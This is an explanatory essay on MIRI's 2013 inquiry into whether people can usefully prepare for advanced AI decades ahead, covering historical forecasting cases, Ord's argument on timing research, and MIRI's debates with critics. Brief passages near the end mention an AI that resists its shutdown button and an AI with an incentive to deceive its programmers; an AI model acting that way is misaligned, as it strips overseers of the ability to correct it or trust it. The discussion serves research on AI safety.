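# "Can We Know What to Do about AI?": Luke Muehlhauser's 2013 inquiry into planning decades ahead

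## The question and how it was investigated

"Can we know what to do about AI?" was a research project that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ran in the summer of 2013. It investigated whether people can usefully prepare for advanced artificial intelligence several decades before anyone builds it, using earlier attempts to plan that far ahead as evidence. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, framed the question and asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to look into the historical cases. The title is the subject line of their email exchange, which MIRI published with the initial findings that September.

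MIRI, a nonprofit that Muehlhauser ran from 2011 to 2015, was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2012, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It was mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Muehlhauser explained this concern in *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, arguing that nobody knows how to give an AI benevolent goals, so an AI that rapidly improved itself would by default steer the world towards disaster. MIRI proposed to address this through Friendly AI research, its name at the time for mathematical work on making a future AGI safe by design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, led that work.

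According to conversation notes from Open Philanthropy (2013), MIRI had turned from strategy research to technical research at the start of 2013. Muehlhauser was now paying Sinick to argue that such research came too early to help. When Sinick announced the project in *Can we know what to do about AI?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, he called it part of an effort to "steel-man" objections to MIRI's mission, which means putting them in their strongest form before answering them.

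### Aaronson's question

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who works mainly on quantum computing, raised the objection in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), his long essay on free will. A few pages of it discuss people who expect AIs smarter than the smartest humans in perhaps 50 to 200 years. Aaronson considered them scientific conservatives, not cranks, on the question of what physics allows, since they merely follow conventional thinking about physics and the brain to its conclusion. His doubt was practical. Even if we agreed that making such AIs friendly was the greatest problem facing humanity, he asked, given how little we know about AI, "how on earth should we act on that conclusion?" He also asked how anyone could be confident that the steps we took would not backfire and make an unfriendly AI more likely.

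Muehlhauser at first read this as separate from Aaronson's other objection, that AI is much further off than its prophets think. He then asked whether Aaronson would still object if he held roughly the probabilities for AI's arrival given in *When will AI be created?* (Muehlhauser 2013). Aaronson said no. *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick 2013) reports his answer that giving any significant weight to AI within a few decades would almost certainly have changed his views about the most pressing tasks. He gave it no such weight. The economist Robin Hanson's blog post *Aaronson on Singularity* quotes an earlier piece in which Aaronson put human-level AI many centuries or even millennia away, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson recalls that around 2008 he thought the worries "comically premature".

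That answer doesn't quite fit the essay, where Aaronson says a person could raise the objection "even if one accepts their timescales". A decade later, he also gave a reason that does not depend on dates, telling Filan (2023) that he had kept his distance from AI safety because it had no research programme. He argued that a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or experiments, because researchers need something outside themselves to show them when they are wrong, and that for decades the field had neither. The objection was therefore worth debating even with someone who expected AI fairly soon.

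Muehlhauser gave Sinick a revised version of Aaronson's objection: granting that AI is somewhat likely to arrive during the latter half of this century, how could anyone know what to do about it so far in advance? He acknowledged that this was not quite Aaronson's own objection. It was also harder for MIRI to answer, because arguing about when AI would arrive could no longer settle it.

### Proposition P

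In his first email, of 15 June 2013, Muehlhauser guessed that many weak arguments and historical examples would support the claim, which he labelled P, that it is very hard to improve specific distant events through highly targeted actions or policies undertaken today. He listed three ways such an action could fail. It might have no lasting effect, for example if everyone forgets a piece of mathematics before it matters. It might address the wrong problem, for example by solving the safety problems of a kind of AI that nobody ends up building. Or it might backfire. The first two failures waste money and talent, but the third leaves the world worse off than doing nothing would have.

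In a LessWrong discussion of Aaronson's essay, one participant thought the worry about backfiring was overstated, since nobody supposes that research on a hard mathematical problem is as likely to reduce our understanding of it as to increase it. Another replied that understanding was the wrong measure, because if careful and careless developers are in a race, fundamental progress in AI could help the careless ones just as much. But Aaronson had written about steps people take to make AI friendly, and presumably did not mean AI research in general. The reply therefore applies only to safety work that also makes AI easier to build.

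Muehlhauser thought that if P is true, Friendly AI mathematics is unlikely to improve how AGI turns out, and the most anyone can do this far ahead may be to improve how humanity handles future crises in general. His examples were better decision-making institutions and the spread of rationality. This reasoning draws on the distinction between targeted and broad interventions, a key concept in Beckstead's (2013) doctoral thesis in philosophy, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. A targeted intervention aims at one specific distant event or a narrow class of effects. A broad intervention relies on "unforeseeable benefits from ripple effects", a phrase that EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* takes from Beckstead.

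Muehlhauser (2013) gave an example that July in the interview *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*. Curing iodine deficiency in India might produce thousands of extra first-rate thinkers two generations later, and they might help humanity through a dangerous century. He did not think this likely and offered it only to show the mechanism, which does not require anyone to foresee which danger the thinkers will face. Friendly AI research, by contrast, helps only if the researchers are roughly right about both the danger and the remedy.

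P would not show that broad interventions work, though. Their benefits are spread so thinly that they may be harder to trace than those of a targeted plan. Beckstead told Muehlhauser that he wanted people to study how civilisation had coped with unprecedented challenges, partly to learn how broad or targeted their efforts should be. He called Sinick's project a step in the right direction. He expected that general conditions, such as how well people cooperate and how good their information is, would often matter. But he added that the outcome sometimes depends on a few key actors, like the people who ran the Manhattan Project, and that it is hard to know beforehand who those will be.

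Something can also be very hard and still worth trying. One reader of Sinick's announcement wrote that a convincing case that Friendly AI research could cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 1% would only "possibly" make them reconsider. Another replied that tracking asteroids had cost about $100 million and had removed, on a generous estimate, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. At the same price per unit of risk, a reduction of 9 percentage points would be worth $9 trillion. With stakes this high, a targeted plan with a small chance of success can still deserve support, provided it seldom does harm and there is no better use for the money.

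Sinick took roughly this position when he started. He expected Friendly AI research to do more good than harm, but less good than the best alternatives. He thought AI had not yet advanced far enough for any research programme to have a reasonable chance of reaching AGI, and said he would have to rethink everything if he discovered otherwise.

### From a list of cases to published emails

Muehlhauser was interested in abstract arguments for P, but more interested in history. He wanted to know which past cases resembled AI in the ways that mattered, and what would have happened in each without the action. His first suggestion was *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book on population and resources. Three more came from a paragraph that he and a co-author had cut from an earlier paper because they had no time to check it: Svante Arrhenius on climate change, Leo Szilard's secret patent on the nuclear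 chain reaction, and Norman Rasmussen's study of reactor safety.

Sinick began with quick looks, sending four emails in under two and a half hours on 22 June, one on each of these cases. Muehlhauser agreed to drop Szilard and Rasmussen and to look harder at Arrhenius, but he would not let Sinick drop *The Limits to Growth*. Sinick had judged the book largely by its authors' youth and thin credentials, without establishing what they had got wrong. Muehlhauser answered that this left the two of them with only prior guesses about age and prestige. Sinick then read most of the book and reversed his opinion of it. The episode supports Muehlhauser's insistence and casts some doubt on quick looks, which were all that most of the other cases got.

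On 28 June Muehlhauser sent a further batch of candidates, and on 1 July Sinick gave his verdict on three of them within an hour. The list in his LessWrong announcement has eleven entries, all of them possible examples of people who looked ten or more years ahead and acted on what they saw:

- Arrhenius's prediction of climate change (1896)
- Szilard's attempts to keep his patent from Germany (about 1935)
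- efforts to win the Cold War decades later, such as schooling for gifted children (1950–1980)
- Norbert Wiener's warnings about intelligent machines (1960)
- *The Limits to Growth* and the ideas and actions around it (1972)
- the reactor safety study (1975)
- the Asilomar conference on the safety of recombinant DNA (1975)
- China's one-child policy (1978)
- a think tank that the Ford Foundation set up in India, which may have helped the country recover from its 1991 financial crisis (1980)
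- deliberate long-term efforts to produce revolutionary technologies (undated)
- long-term research on computer security (undated)

Readers suggested many more, and Sinick's replies clarified what kinds of examples he wanted. He rejected mortgages and buildings that take over ten years to complete, because their planners have clear precedents and he wanted more speculative cases. He also wanted people who had pushed for a specific outcome, which ruled out general scientific research. When one reader proposed Constantine's choice of an easily defended capital, Sinick doubted that anything so old could bear on planning for AI. The reader objected that age should not matter if the question is whether our species can carry out long-term plans at all, and that seems right.

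Sinick had to prioritize among possible cases, and at one point he put *The Limits to Growth* aside for Arrhenius because he expected to learn more per hour from that case. Only these two cases and Wiener's produced substantial findings. For background he read Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise*, a book on why predictions fail, and took from it that people forecast best where quick feedback lets them test their ideas. Planners working decades ahead get hardly any such feedback.

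Finally, MIRI published the whole exchange with minor editing, as it had committed to do in advance. Sinick had earlier done the same with the charity evaluator GiveWell on mosquito nets. Because of MIRI's commitment, outsiders can see the inquiry's reversals and the places where its research was thin.

### What was left undone

Many parts of the investigation were thin. In his closing emails, of 14 August, Sinick said that he had not investigated asteroid defence, long-term computer security research or deliberate efforts to produce new technologies. On Asilomar, he had read the Wikipedia article and its references. He found no paper confirming the story about the Ford Foundation, and the researcher he wrote to did not reply.

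Sinick also had not read Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, one of the two books he and Muehlhauser had picked as background. Muehlhauser had also assigned him two chapters by Tetlock on the difficulties of counterfactual history, calling them necessary for the project, but the two men never return to them in the emails. As I read the method's aims, this is the most serious gap, because judging whether an action helped means judging what would have happened without it.

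Sinick nonetheless classed Wiener as a "hedgehog", Tetlock's term for a thinker who relies on one big idea, and counted the case as support for Tetlock's theory.

MIRI said it could not yet draw confident conclusions. It had paused after a few cases to get feedback, and it listed eleven topics still to investigate, including nanotechnology, the Green Revolution and Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. For a companion study, *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?*, MIRI had Sinick apply the same method to events such as the 2008 financial crisis. That study also ended without confident conclusions.

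Muehlhauser had planned to finish with an article replying to the strengthened objection, whatever form it took, but he does not appear to have published one. He later moved to Open Philanthropy, where he returned to the question of when advanced AI might arrive in a short 2016 study.

The list of cases drew the sharpest criticism. A reader of the announcement pointed out that many of the examples are famous because somebody turned out to be prescient or influential, so the ratio of successes to failures is "almost meaningless". Sinick thought "meaningless" was too strong, and replied that he and Muehlhauser wanted to learn what distinguished the successes from the failures, not simply to count them. The critic agreed that this could be interesting.

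The answer is only partly helpful, because if careful planners who failed have been forgotten, careful planning will seem more reliable than it was. The bias also runs the other way, since some forecasts, like those in Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, are famous for failing.

After the initial findings came out, another reader suggested, as a remedy, choosing a domain and studying every long-term prediction in it, for instance in the first 100 studies that a fixed keyword search of a database returns. That would bring in the forgotten cases, but it would have taken far more work than Sinick's summer allowed. It also would not solve a problem the same reader raised, which is that a prediction looks false afterwards if people heed the warning and avert the danger. MIRI most needed to find cases where this had happened.

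## What the historical cases showed

A plan made decades ahead works as intended only if the forecast behind it is right, somebody acts on it, the action has an effect, and the effect is good. Proposition P, the claim that highly targeted action today can hardly ever improve specific distant events, could therefore be true even if people forecast well. The four conditions rarely held together in Sinick's cases and in two longer studies that Katja Grace did for MIRI in 2015.

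### *The Limits to Growth* and the one-child policy

*The Limits to Growth*, by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, sold 12 million copies and became known as a failed prophecy of doom. Before he read it, Sinick thought the book missed an obvious point, which the economist Julian Simon made in 1980. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to find a cheaper substitute.

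Sinick's *Notes on "The Limits to Growth" and surrounding material* correct this. *The Limits to Growth* discusses substitution at length in its fourth chapter and argues that even unlimited resources would not rule out a collapse. Exponentially growing resource use would produce exponentially growing pollution unless people curbed the pollution. The cost of removing pollution climbs steeply as the amount left approaches zero, so cleanup might eventually fall behind, and enough pollution could cause a collapse. The book's main claim was that society will probably collapse by 2100 if resource use keeps growing exponentially. Many critics had instead accused it of predicting a collapse before 2000.

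Nobody can check a claim about 2100 yet, but researchers have compared World3, the computer model behind the book, with what has happened since. Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) compared four of the model's scenarios with the data and found that two fitted best. In one, the world has twice the resources first assumed and pollution causes a sharp decline. In the other, new technology keeps the decline moderate. These two scenarios hardly diverge before 2020, so the data could not show which the world is following. In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2024), Nebel, Kling and colleagues adjusted the parameters of the model's 2005 version to fit the data better, and it again produced a collapse beginning in the coming decade. They found that the adjustment mainly made most quantities peak higher and a few years later.

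Vipul Naik, whom Sinick consulted in 2013, pointed out that a model can imply modest changes in the near future and drastic ones later, so its early success is poor evidence for the drastic ones. The forecast has not been contradicted so far. There is little to report on the other three questions. The book discussed remedies only in theory and recommended no policies, and Sinick never established whether any government had acted on it.

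China may have acted on a similar fear when it adopted its one-child policy, though Sinick was unsure whether concern about natural resources was the real motive. According to the figures he found, fertility fell from 5.9 children per woman in 1970 to 2.63 in 1980, and later to 1.63. About three quarters of the decline had happened by 1980, before the policy could have had much effect, and fertility might have kept falling without it. The policy's effects on welfare are just as hard to estimate. Parents with fewer children could invest more in each one, but the state violated human rights, many families chose to have boys, and people put great effort into enforcing or evading the policy. Sinick guessed that it did more harm than good. He classified it as a targeted intervention whose expected value could have been positive or negative.

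### Arrhenius on climate change

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much the Earth would warm if the air contained more carbon dioxide. He found that the warming depends on the ratio by which the concentration grows, and not on the amount added. In modern notation:

ΔT = S × log₂(C / C₀)

Here C₀ is the original concentration, C is the new one, and S is the warming that one doubling causes. The concentration before industrialisation was about 280 parts per million. At 560, C/C₀ is 2, and log₂ 2 = 1, so the warming equals S, which is about 3°C on today's central estimate. Adding another 280 parts per million, to reach 840, causes only about 1.75°C more. A second 3°C of warming would require a concentration of 1,120 parts per million.

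The paragraph that Muehlhauser had cut from his earlier paper credited Arrhenius with predicting the warming from a doubling of atmospheric CO2 to within 2°C. That claim fits the 4°C estimate in Arrhenius's later popular book better than the 5 to 6°C in his 1896 paper. The result was nonetheless remarkable for someone without modern climate theory or data, and scientists still use an equation of the same form.

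Arrhenius was wrong about two things that mattered more for policy. He greatly underestimated how fast emissions would grow, because he did not foresee how widely people would use fossil fuels. He also expected warming to benefit humanity. MIRI concluded that if more people had believed him and burned fossil fuels faster for humanitarian reasons, they would have done harm. This is the project's clearest example of how a plan can backfire even when the physics behind it is sound.

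But most people ignored Arrhenius, so the harm is hypothetical. The argument also assumes that anyone who took him seriously would have accepted his opinion of the benefits. They might instead have studied the subject and found his mistake decades sooner.

Knut Ångström also objected at the time, with a rival model in which extra carbon dioxide caused no warming, and later scientists expected the oceans to absorb most of the gas. Sinick was inclined to discount Ångström because Arrhenius seemed the more accomplished scientist, the same kind of shortcut that had misled him about *The Limits to Growth*. He wanted to know how confident Arrhenius could reasonably have been, but the question is not settled in the published emails.

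### Wiener on automation

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), went further than Arrhenius by pressing for action. He believed that without countermeasures, automation would make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause an economic crisis far worse than the Great Depression. He tried to persuade trade unions to lobby against replacing workers with machines. Union leaders did not respond in the mid-1940s, but in 1949 he got a better hearing from Walter Reuther, the president of the United Automobile Workers. Muehlhauser and Sinick mention no policy that resulted.

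Sinick considered Wiener's views naive, at least in hindsight, because they left out how markets adjust and how growth benefits the poor. MIRI agreed that the crisis had not come but added that it might eventually. Wiener gave no date and predicted the crisis only if nobody prevented it, so it is hard to say what would have refuted his forecast.

In a 1960 paper Wiener gave a different warning, that people might program machines to behave destructively without intending to, and that the machines might act too fast for anyone to understand and stop them. Muehlhauser admired Wiener's remark that machines will do what we ask of them and not what we ought to ask. Sinick found the paper too unspecific to score, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure forecasting accuracy. Engineers could still use such a warning, because they need to know how a machine might go wrong more than when.

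Sinick also reported that Wiener didn't seem to have changed his mind much in response to evidence, and MIRI repeated this in its summary. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and regular LessWrong contributor, asked what evidence Sinick meant. Wiener began writing on the subject in 1947 and died in 1964, so he had little time to be proved wrong. His later article on the social consequences of automation no longer mentioned unemployment, and Dai argued that Wiener would have repeated his warning about it there if he had still thought it urgent.

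Sinick replied that he no longer remembered what he had been thinking and "may not have had good reasons" for the statement. His best guess was that he had relied on a general belief that people seldom seek out other views. Dai objected that a project meant to gather evidence should not present its author's prior beliefs as findings. Sinick thought it made little difference. His main conclusion, that Wiener's case is no evidence against forecasting AI, holds whether Wiener reasoned badly or was never wrong. However, his use of the case to support Tetlock's view that hedgehogs forecast badly depends on Wiener having been wrong.

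### Reactor safety and an Indian think tank

Norman Rasmussen's 1975 study of nuclear power plants estimated that an accident damaging a reactor's core would happen once in 20,000 years of reactor operation. By 1979, when the accident at Three Mile Island occurred, plants had operated for only about 500 reactor-years. If accidents happen independently and at Rasmussen's rate, the chance of at least one in that time is:

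1 − (1 − 1/20,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 2.5%

That is one chance in 40. If the true rate had been one per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance would have been about 39%, or 16 times as high. The accident would therefore be strong evidence that Rasmussen was too optimistic if his study had covered Three Mile Island's type of reactor, but Sinick found that it did not. If Sinick is right, the accident shows less about Rasmussen's calculations than about the danger of applying his figure to every reactor.

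Muehlhauser originally suggested the case because he had read that Rasmussen correctly predicted several details of the accident. But with 21 volumes of small predictions, a reader can pick out successes afterwards. The study's lasting contribution was its method, probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of a disaster from the chances of the failures that could lead to it.

The Ford Foundation story would be the best success on the list if it were true. The economist Lant Pritchett told GiveWell that the foundation had set up a think tank about ten years before India's 1991 financial crisis, and that it had influenced most of the people who then chose the right policies. He put the benefit to India in the trillions of dollars, and said the think tank had seemed to have no impact during those ten years. Pritchett based his account on personal contact with some of the people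 involved, and Sinick could not confirm it. Even if confirmed, the story would support broad interventions, because the think tank spread general ideas about economic liberalisation and nothing in Pritchett's account suggests that its founders foresaw the crisis.

### Asilomar

MIRI returned to two of the neglected cases in 2015 and studied them properly. One was Asilomar, where biologists met in February 1975 to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, meaning DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, asked whether this really was an example of early action on a distant risk. She chose six features that make AI safety work look unlikely to succeed:

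- the problem is new
- few leading scientists are concerned about it
- the prediction is complicated
- the remedy is of little use for anything else
- there is little feedback on whether the remedy works
- people act fifteen years or more before they expect the danger

Like the risks from AI, those discussed at Asilomar were fairly new and hard to assess, and a mistake might have been too damaging to learn from. But the conference was organised by leading scientists, three of whom had won Nobel Prizes by 2002, and the dangers they had in mind were immediate. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford had already joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from a common gut bacterium, and Berg had postponed putting the result into living bacteria after another scientist objected. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away.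 Grace found no sign that anyone had foreseen the technology many years ahead.

It was an impressive piece of collective action. In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists to suspend certain experiments, and every laboratory complied. The conference then replaced the moratorium with guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health made these a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

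The dangers turned out to be close to non-existent. The scientists may still have been right to worry, because a small chance of a catastrophe can justify precautions, and experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known better. The precautions also improved general laboratory safety, which had suffered as people from other fields rushed in without training in handling microbes. They probably helped scientists avoid government regulation as well, and MIRI left open whether that was good for society.

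It is harder to say whether the guidelines would have worked against a real danger. They relied partly on bacteria meant to be too weak to survive outside the laboratory, but these proved hardier than the scientists believed. Grace also points out that the value of such precautions depends on what escapes. Suppose a dangerous organism gets out about once a month, and better procedures halve the rate. This halves the harm if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but only delays the disaster by about a month if it destroys civilisation.

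### Szilárd's patent

Grace's other study changed MIRI's account of the physicist Leó Szilárd. In 2013 MIRI had written that he assigned his patent on the nuclear chain reaction in a way that ensured it would stay secret from the Nazis. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which presents her findings, says it is unclear whether he wanted to keep the technology secret or to bring it to the military's attention, and that the patent did neither.

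Szilárd applied for the patent in 1934. Passages from Grace's study in AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* show that the British War Office declined to keep it secret. The Admiralty agreed to in February 1936, after Szilárd wrote that the process could contribute to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. The document stayed secret until 1949, but it contained little that could have helped Germany, where chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 without it.

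The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that Szilárd never expected a patent to stop the Germans. A secret military patent would force British security and technical experts to examine the idea closely, and he hoped they would then pay for research, but they did not. Wellerstein thinks their reaction was understandable. Szilárd had described what would happen if an element released more than one neutron when struck by one, but nobody knew of such an element. He was not thinking of fission, and much of the patent relied on reactions that would not have worked. Szilárd eventually gave up on the idea. In *The Intellectual Migration* he recalls writing to the Admiralty to suggest withdrawing the patent after his experiments with indium failed.

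Sinick had dismissed the case in 2013 because he thought it obvious that so much concentrated energy could be destructive. The harder part of the forecast was believing that a chain reaction was possible at all, at a time when Wellerstein says people could reasonably take Szilárd for a crank. MIRI's first account therefore underrated Szilárd's foresight, though it also gave him too much credit for what he did with it.

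Szilárd achieved more once the danger was close. After the discovery of fission, he persuaded physicists in the United States, Britain and Denmark not to publish work on chain reactions. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused and published his measurement of the neutrons that fission releases. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, the attempt at self-censorship then largely collapsed. MIRI says Joliot-Curie's paper caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Still, the campaign led to a system for reviewing sensitive papers, which later became part of the Manhattan Project's secrecy. Grace concluded that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German programme in expectation, though this may have mattered little because the programme fell far behind for other reasons.

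He is best known for the 1939 letter to President Roosevelt that he wrote with Albert Einstein, but it seems to have mattered less than its fame suggests. It led to a small advisory committee on uranium. Wellerstein traces the bomb programme instead to a British report of 1941, which the committee's chairman failed to pass on. A British visitor then brought the report's conclusions to Vannevar Bush, a leading American science administrator, who took over the research and accelerated it.

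### Foresight without useful action

In these cases, accurate foresight was often neither enough for useful action nor necessary for it. Arrhenius understood the warming effect of carbon dioxide but would have given bad advice about it. Szilárd foresaw the chain reaction, but his patent achieved almost nothing. The biologists at Asilomar prepared for dangers that hardly existed, but still made laboratories safer. None of the cases that Sinick or Grace could check is a clear example of someone carrying out a targeted plan decades ahead and achieving the good they intended.

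This supports P only weakly, because hardly anybody in these cases tried such a plan. The one-child policy comes closest, and nobody has established whether it did good or harm. According to AI Impacts, a shortage of successes justifies pessimism if people often attempt this kind of plan and fail, but not if they rarely attempt it. When Grace asked Wellerstein for other examples of people who foresaw a problem many years ahead and did something useful about it, he could think only of the hydrogen bomb and war with nuclear rockets. People had predicted both by the end of the Second World War, but did little about either except invest in the technology.

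Szilárd's case also suggests a benefit of early work that P leaves out. Weart, a historian of physics, writes that when fission made nuclear energy and secrecy urgent, Szilárd alone had been concentrating on them for more than five years. Wellerstein thinks the patent was useful mainly because it kept him interested in the subject. When Szilárd heard about fission, he could quickly tell which of his ideas were good, and he began asking other physicists for secrecy while Enrico Fermi still thought a fission bomb too speculative to worry about. Muehlhauser had feared that early researchers might solve the wrong problem. Szilárd largely did, but the work still left him better prepared than anyone else when fission was discovered.

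## When early research is worth doing

Szilárd's early work proved useful even though his plan failed. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), the philosopher Toby Ord gave a general answer to the question of what kinds of work should come early. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, and Ord's main example was AI.

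### Ord's argument

Ord imagines someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the greatest risk, or that she worked on the wrong part of it. Perhaps research on regulation would have mattered more, or mainstream AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. She could not be blamed for failing to foresee this, but she took a risk she could have avoided by waiting. Ord attributes the problem to nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. Other things being equal, an hour of work is therefore worth more the later it is done.

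This claim is weaker than Proposition P. Someone who accepts it can believe that targeted research today would do some good and still think the same research would do much more good in twenty years.

However, Ord describes four effects that favour starting early. One is course setting. If a movement is training the wrong kind of specialist, it loses less by finding out now than in ten years. Another is self-improvement, such as getting a degree or making an organisation run better, because people who do this early benefit for longer.

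Growth is the most powerful of the four. Money invested at a few per cent a year above inflation buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruitment can do far better, and Ord thinks an hour of early recruitment could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He adds that growing too fast may change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

The last effect is serial depth. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, no matter how many builders there are, and some research may also have to be done in order. Ord was least sure of this effect. The examples he knew from business suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most, and he couldn't say how the benefit of starting early compared with the danger of working on the wrong problem.

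Ord concluded that people should mostly build general-purpose resources first, such as money, influence and supporters, and leave most research on specific risks for later. Specific research now could plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same research later, while work on building resources or setting direction could be worth ten times as much. If both figures are relative to the same later research, an hour of recruitment in 2014 was worth more than a hundred hours of technical work. Ord presented these figures as plausible guesses and did not derive them from data.

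Muehlhauser thought early research was still worth doing in some cases. It may show whether a risk is real, or which part of it matters. It may also make a subject respectable enough for academics to take up. It helps with fundraising too, because supporters lose interest in a cause that stays abstract for years. In each case the research is valuable for its effect on later work, though its results may matter very little.

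### A worked example

Waiting is only better if there is still time to act afterwards. As an illustration, suppose that a year of research done later is worth 1 if it comes before the danger and 0 if it comes too late. Let q be the chance that it comes too late, and let d be the value of the same year of research done now. The expected value of waiting is 1 − q, so early work wins when:

d > 1 − q

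If d = 0.1, the top of Ord's range, early work is better only if q is above 90%. If d = 0.5, it is better if q is above 50%.

Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. If the danger arrives with such AI, putting off all research from 2014 until 2040 meant a q of about 50%. At d = 0.1, waiting would still have been worth five times as much as starting in 2014. At d = 0.5, the two would have been equal. Few people would propose so long a delay. A shorter one lowers q but also raises d, because it leaves less time for the view to improve.

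The formula assumes that early work is worth the same whenever the danger comes. If the danger comes soon, however, the early work may be all that anyone has. Let a be its value in that case, and keep d for the case where there would have been time to wait. Early work then wins when:

q × a > (1 − q) × (1 − d)

With q = 20%, a has to be above 2 if d = 0.5 and above 3.6 if d = 0.1. Neither value is absurd for a field with a handful of researchers, so someone who accepts Ord's pessimism about d could still reasonably start at once.

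Investment, by contrast, favors waiting. If money doubles in the meantime, the funds for one year of research now would pay for two years later, and early work is better in the simple version only when d > 2(1 − q). At d = 0.5, q then has to be above 75%. The formulas also leave out serial depth and the chance that early work backfires. They compare only doing all the work now with doing all of it later, but the first few researchers on a problem usually achieve more per person than the next hundred. This is a reason to do some work at both times.

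### MIRI's reasons for starting at once

Eight months before Ord's essay, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser debated much the same question with three critics of MIRI's strategy: Holden Karnofsky, who co-led GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford and now the head of the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript.

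Karnofsky wanted to wait for better tools. He thought Friendly AI was so hard that nobody should attempt it until more advanced AI had made it orders of magnitude easier. He said the right place to work on it was "the laboratory where you're able to poke your AI", and that pure theory was a poor substitute. According to MIRI's summary of the disagreements, Yudkowsky replied that AI might develop too fast to leave any time for the work once the tools were good. He also doubted that people could build an AI that was both safe and very helpful with these problems. In the terms of the worked example, Karnofsky thought d was tiny and Yudkowsky thought q was large.

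They also disagreed about whether other people would do the work anyway. Steinhardt thought that developers would have an incentive to make AI learn the right goals before it became superhuman, though he knew of nobody working on this. Yudkowsky expected that nobody would be working on it in 30 years either. Amodei had suggested that people might eventually agree that AI was imminent, and that everyone would then take its safety seriously. If he was right, early researchers risked duplicating what a much larger field would do later.

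Steinhardt argued that the more technical safety work researchers have done, the later in an AI's development someone can add the results, a trade-off that Ord's essay does not cover. Building safety in from the start takes the least technical work, but it requires persuading developers much earlier. Yudkowsky had little hope of handing finished results to a project that had ignored safety until then, so he thought the research had to come before the design.

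Muehlhauser's reasons differed from Yudkowsky's. He said that MIRI had to start making technical progress "since no one else will", but that his case rested largely on other reasons. He expected that some facts about strategy could be learned only by trying to design safe systems. He also said that technical problems attracted more capable people than strategy did, and that academics took more interest in them. These reasons are close to the exceptions Ord allowed, so Muehlhauser and Ord disagreed less than their conclusions suggest.

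Yudkowsky defended work on the Löbian obstacle, one of MIRI's main problems, in a similar way. The obstacle, named after a theorem in logic, is the difficulty of getting an AI to prove that it can trust a successor that reasons as it does. He told Steinhardt that the problem would probably turn out to be irrelevant to real AI, but that it was valuable because he could state it precisely enough for others to work on, which was rare. This is a sound defence of early research, but the work should then be judged by how many good researchers the problem attracted and what they learned, and a proof would count for little by itself.

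The conversation also contains a good example of serial depth. Yudkowsky proposed designing an AI that pursues goals but has no incentive to stop people from pressing its shutdown button, a basic case of corrigibility. Steinhardt agreed that this problem mattered but thought it was too early to work on it, because the hard version depended on solving other problems first, such as how an AI should reason about an environment that includes itself. If several such problems must be solved in order, extra researchers in the final years cannot fully make up for a late start.

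MIRI gave its most careful defence the following year. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, conceded that most of the work could not begin before anyone had a design for smarter-than-human AI. They chose problems by four criteria, and most of these address a reason that Ord gave for waiting:

- People can make progress on the problem today, and almost any advanced AI would face it, whether it arrives in ten years or a hundred.
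- Few others are working on it, and ordinary AI research may not solve it.
- A solution would help with making AI safe in particular, and not only with making it more capable.
- Nobody could safely leave it to an AI, as they might leave computer vision.

The last criterion is also an answer to Karnofsky. If an AI has an incentive to deceive its programmers, they shouldn't rely on it to help work out how to remove that incentive. But this applies only to the parts of the problem where trust is at stake, and Soares and Fallenstein accepted that people could hand other parts to early advanced systems.

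Soares and Fallenstein used the history of chess to show why theory should come first. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches a tree of possible moves. No computer could search the whole tree, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts were meant to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of general intelligence before anyone built it.

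Their section on why to start now is less convincing. They admit that early work may prove irrelevant, but answer that failing to prepare at all would be much riskier. That is true, but Ord and Karnofsky were comparing preparation now with preparation later, not with doing nothing.

### Alexander and Hanson

A commenter on Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, argued for waiting by imagining Alan Turing trying to prevent computer hacking in 1945. Turing might have advised people to lock their punch cards in a box where German spies couldn't read them. Alexander replied in *No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work* (2015). He was over 95% confident that AI would eventually become powerful enough for our survival to depend on its goals. He was only about 50% confident that useful research was already possible, and about as confident that people should therefore start.

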